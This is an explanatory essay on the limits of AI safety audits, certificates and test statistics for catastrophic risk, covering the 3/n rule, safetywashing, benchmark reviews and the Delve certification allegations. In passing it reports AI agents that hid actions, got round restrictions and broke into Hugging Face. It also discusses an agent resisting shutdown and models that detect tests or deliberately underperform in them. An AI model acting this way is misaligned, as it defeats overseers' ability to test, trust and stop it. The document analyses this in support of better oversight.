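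The new names are good evidence that official emphasis had changed, but not of why it changed. Both governments acted before OWASP published its list of agent risks and before the Alliance announced its Annex, so neither document can have been the cause. A new administration in Washington and both governments' interest in economic growth are more obvious candidates. The British change does not clearly show less attention to extreme risk, since a biological weapon could kill far more people than the harms that ministers dropped from the list.

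### Habituation to small failures

The third worry is that people who recover from many small failures will assume they can recover from any failure. That assumption would come from experience, so stricter definitions wouldn't prevent it. A team that restores a database every month could become complacent whether it reports the failures as "loss of control" or "agent error".

Habituation might explain why OpenAI's early warning in May 2026 did not lead to a full response, but poor communication could equally explain it, and a single case can't separate the two. Businesses can also put most odd behaviour down to unpredictable output. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Business Standard quotes, thinks it a bad idea to let AI systems carry out their own plans for that reason, and not because they are "devious, or malicious, or inventing their own agendas". His explanation is probably right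 for most failures in an office. But staff who have correctly given it many times may give it again, without checking, when a failure has a different cause.

Stix and colleagues do not want to call small failures losses of control, but they accept that some may be "canaries in the coal mine" for worse events. Whether anyone notices these warnings depends partly on what companies write down. If an incident log contains only the cost and the time to recovery, cheap failures will all look alike. A log could also record whether the agent hid what it did, whether it got round a restriction, and whether the behaviour returned after a repair. OpenAI's agents would have stood out on the last two measures before they broke into Hugging Face.

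## Whether certificates and audits give false assurance about extreme risk

Customers often see a supplier's certificates but rarely see its incident log. A certificate for an AI system can show that the company has a procedure for dealing with some danger, or that the procedure worked in a test. Neither is enough to show that a catastrophe is unlikely, though readers of the certificate may conclude that it is.

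An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mostly covers procedures. AIUC-1 adds tests, and the Catastrophic Risk Annex will too if it goes to plan. The Cloud Security Alliance said the Annex would cover the "highest-impact, lowest-probability risks" of advanced AI, and promised to turn them into something professionals can "measure, test, and trust". But passing a test provides less evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

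The power company's drills measure only how reliably the switch shuts down the AI agent on its grid. To work out the chance of a disaster, the company would also need to know how often the agent will do something dangerous. Suppose the switch fails one time in 100 and the agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 years. If the two are unrelated, they should coincide about once in 100,000 years. But an agent that resists shutdown would cause both the danger and the failure, and the figure could then be close to once in 1,000 years.

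### What clean tests can show

Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates the rule that after n operations without a given complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

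The rule comes from the chance of a clean record. If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

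After 300 clean drills, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests. Running one a minute, day and night, would take nearly six years, although a company could run simulated tests in parallel. Even one in a million would be far too high a rate for catastrophes, because a system that people use ten million times a day would average ten of them daily.

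Software engineers studied this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cited a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. They concluded that no one could validate such low failure rates in complex software, even by combining testing with models of how software improves as people fix it and arguments from good engineering practice.

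*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. One widely used set contains 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. At one in 1,000 the chance rises to 59%, and at one in 10,000 to 95%. Testers would then expect a clean result whether or not the model is dangerous.

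Kaur also shows that better tests can provide more evidence of safety than additional ones. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and gets no harmful result, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to prompts that a dangerous model fails one time in 1,000 and an acceptable one half as often. But the team needs to practise on a model it knows to be dangerous to establish the 90% figure. Developers can build such a model for some harms, such as knowledge of weapons, but nobody has a system known to be capable of taking permanent control from humanity.

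### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they are typical of real use, and that the system stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for rare disasters.

Tests are often less independent than they look, because their designers write many variations on a few templates. For example, 300 drills might come from 12 templates, with 25 drills each, and the results within each template might be only slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical). By the standard correction that Kaur uses, those 300 drills provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 3.4%.

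Making tests typical of a situation that has never occurred is harder still. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for failures that nobody has thought of. The method tracks how often testing turns up a new type of failure, and calculates an upper limit on the chance that the next use will produce another. A developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. This improves on checking only for known problems. But the basic version assumes that testers draw their tasks from real use, and ordinary records contain few situations in which an AI system could cause a national disaster. The limit also doesn't measure severity, so a remaining chance of 0.1% could consist entirely of formatting errors or include a blackout.

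When a dangerous task takes several steps, the assurance that a clean test record gives depends on whether the system keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four steps, in which testers try each step ten times and the agent fails every time. If a failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record can support a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports the claim for only ten attempts. An agent that still has a stolen password after a failed break-in is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test, which the test does not check.

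AI systems also change often. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to regain full confidence is to run the software for a long time without seeing one. A model update can change far more than a repair, so the results of even 3 million tests without a failure may soon be out of date.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In Anthropic's 2026 re-runs of one break-in, the model stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes the more worrying possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests and shows dangerous abilities only after release. As with the power company's scheduled drills, more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

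### Comfort and "safetywashing"

Audits can reassure people even though they can reveal little about rare disasters. The accounting scholar Michael Power offered an explanation in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes audits as rituals of verification. He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's systems for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to be easier to audit. The audit then reassures outsiders because they know that somebody has looked, whether or not the work has improved.

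Power's theory fits an AI management certificate well. It also suggests that a company might prefer four scheduled drills to one unannounced drill because scheduled drills leave tidier records. But the theory does not show that any particular audit is ineffective, since a ritual can still catch real faults, as a pilot's checklist does.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word for misleadingly presenting improvements in a model's general abilities as improvements in safety. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on various safety benchmarks (standardised tests). A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and −100% that one was the reverse of the other. They made a similar comparison with the computing power used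 in training.

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks largely tracked models' general ability. The correlation with general ability was 82% for a test of whether models recognise ethical considerations and 81% for one on common misconceptions, so a developer could raise both scores just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on other benchmarks. They were more likely to repeat users' opinions back to them, and they knew more that could help someone make a biological weapon.

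An improvement can be real despite a high correlation, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect however its developer achieved it. It is misleading to present the improvement as the result of special work on safety, or as evidence that overall risk has fallen. Ren and colleagues studied benchmarks, not audits or certificates, so their result is not evidence that certificates mislead anyone, but a certificate can have the same weaknesses as the tests behind it.

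Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance. Just two tested for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Most relied on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and the rest would count a rude answer and a working recipe for nerve gas as one failure each.

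Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran safety benchmarks for AI agents on models released in 2024 and 2025. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B scored best at not carrying out harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. On one benchmark, a program that labelled every case "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models. The benchmarks measure different things, so they need not agree, but a buyer who sees only one "safety score" would not know that another test might reverse the ranking. According to the interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), some people who design such tests do not know how others use them.

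### The Delve allegations

The clearest recent allegations of misleading certificates concern ordinary security. Delve, a startup, sells software that helps companies obtain security and privacy certifications, including SOC 2 reports. In March 2026 an anonymous customer (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*) accused it of supplying invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and of writing auditors' conclusions for them. The customer also said that their own company could publish a page listing its security measures before doing any of the work, and that the page listed a penetration test (a simulated attack) the company had never commissioned.

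According to deepdelver, Delve had already denied everything when customers asked about a leak of their audit reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, quietly dropped it.

According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, and all 259 that covered a period of operation recorded no security incidents. Cyber Matters considers the second figure almost impossible, but its likelihood depends on how common incidents were. If each company had a 1% chance of an incident during the period, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 had one. At 5% each, the chance would be less than one in 500,000. Audit reports share a lot of standard wording, so similarity alone does not prove fraud. Conclusions written before an auditor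 had seen any evidence would be a much stronger sign of it.

Even if every allegation is true, the case shows only that a certificate can be false and that customers may not notice. It does not concern catastrophic AI risk. There, even an honest auditor could give false assurance by reporting successful drills, if readers think the drills prove more than they do. Nobody can yet hold a certificate under the Annex. Critics predict false assurance about an AI catastrophe, but nobody has documented it yet.

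The lack of cases is not very reassuring, though. If people trust a certificate and expect a disaster once in a million years when the true rate is once in a hundred, the certificate will probably appear correct for decades. The Annex's pilot audits will have the same difficulty. The Cloud Security Alliance intends them to prove that its safeguards are "auditable and meaningful". They can show whether two auditors reach the same verdict, but they are unlikely to show whether a safeguard would prevent a catastrophe.

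### What audits do well

Audits are much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a company has no shutdown switch, an auditor can discover that by asking to see one, without any statistics. Similarly, if testers can reproduce a harmful answer, the model is capable of giving it, no matter how many other tests come back clean.

Clean tests also help rule out common failures. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 independent prompts by luck. A company worried about an accounting agent inventing figures can therefore learn a lot from a test of ordinary size.

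Audits also create records that people can re-examine when they learn what to look for. Anthropic discovered its break-ins by searching the records of old tests. In Delve's case, the leaked reports let customers compare what they had received. Without audits, customers would rely more on marketing, where suppliers are even less likely to mention what nobody has tested. False assurance is therefore a weak reason to abolish certificates, though it is a reason to change what they state.

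### What an honest certificate would say

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results. It includes the exact number of independent tests and failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, and how often the same tests catch a model known to be dangerous. If a harm is probably too rare to show up in any feasible number of tests, the developer would have to say so and explain what other evidence it relies on.

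Published AI evaluations often lack details needed to judge how much assurance they provide. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. In Yu and colleagues' review, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly described their blind spots.

For the power company's shutdown switch, an honest certificate might look like this (the details are invented):

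| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent that schedules repairs and routes electricity, on the company's own servers. The auditor did not examine how the developer trained the model. |
| Model version | The model and surrounding software installed on 1 March. The certificate lapses if either changes. |
| Test conditions | 300 unannounced shutdowns over three months of normal work. The agent had no access to the schedule. |
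| Result | All 300 succeeded within 60 seconds. If the drills were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. |
| Untested scenarios | Copies of the agent on other servers, an agent that recognises drills, and a shutdown during a regional emergency. |
| Chance of a catastrophe | The auditor did not estimate it. |

A grid operator could use this document to see that the switch is reasonably dependable in normal conditions, and could choose what to test next from its list of untested scenarios. The document would also be hard to mistake for evidence that the agent could never cause a disaster.

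A supplier has little reason to publish a more candid certificate while its competitors' certificates contain only the words "safeguard met", because customers may see its candour as a sign of weakness. The standards body could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to make the same disclosures. The Alliance still has time to do this in the Annex.
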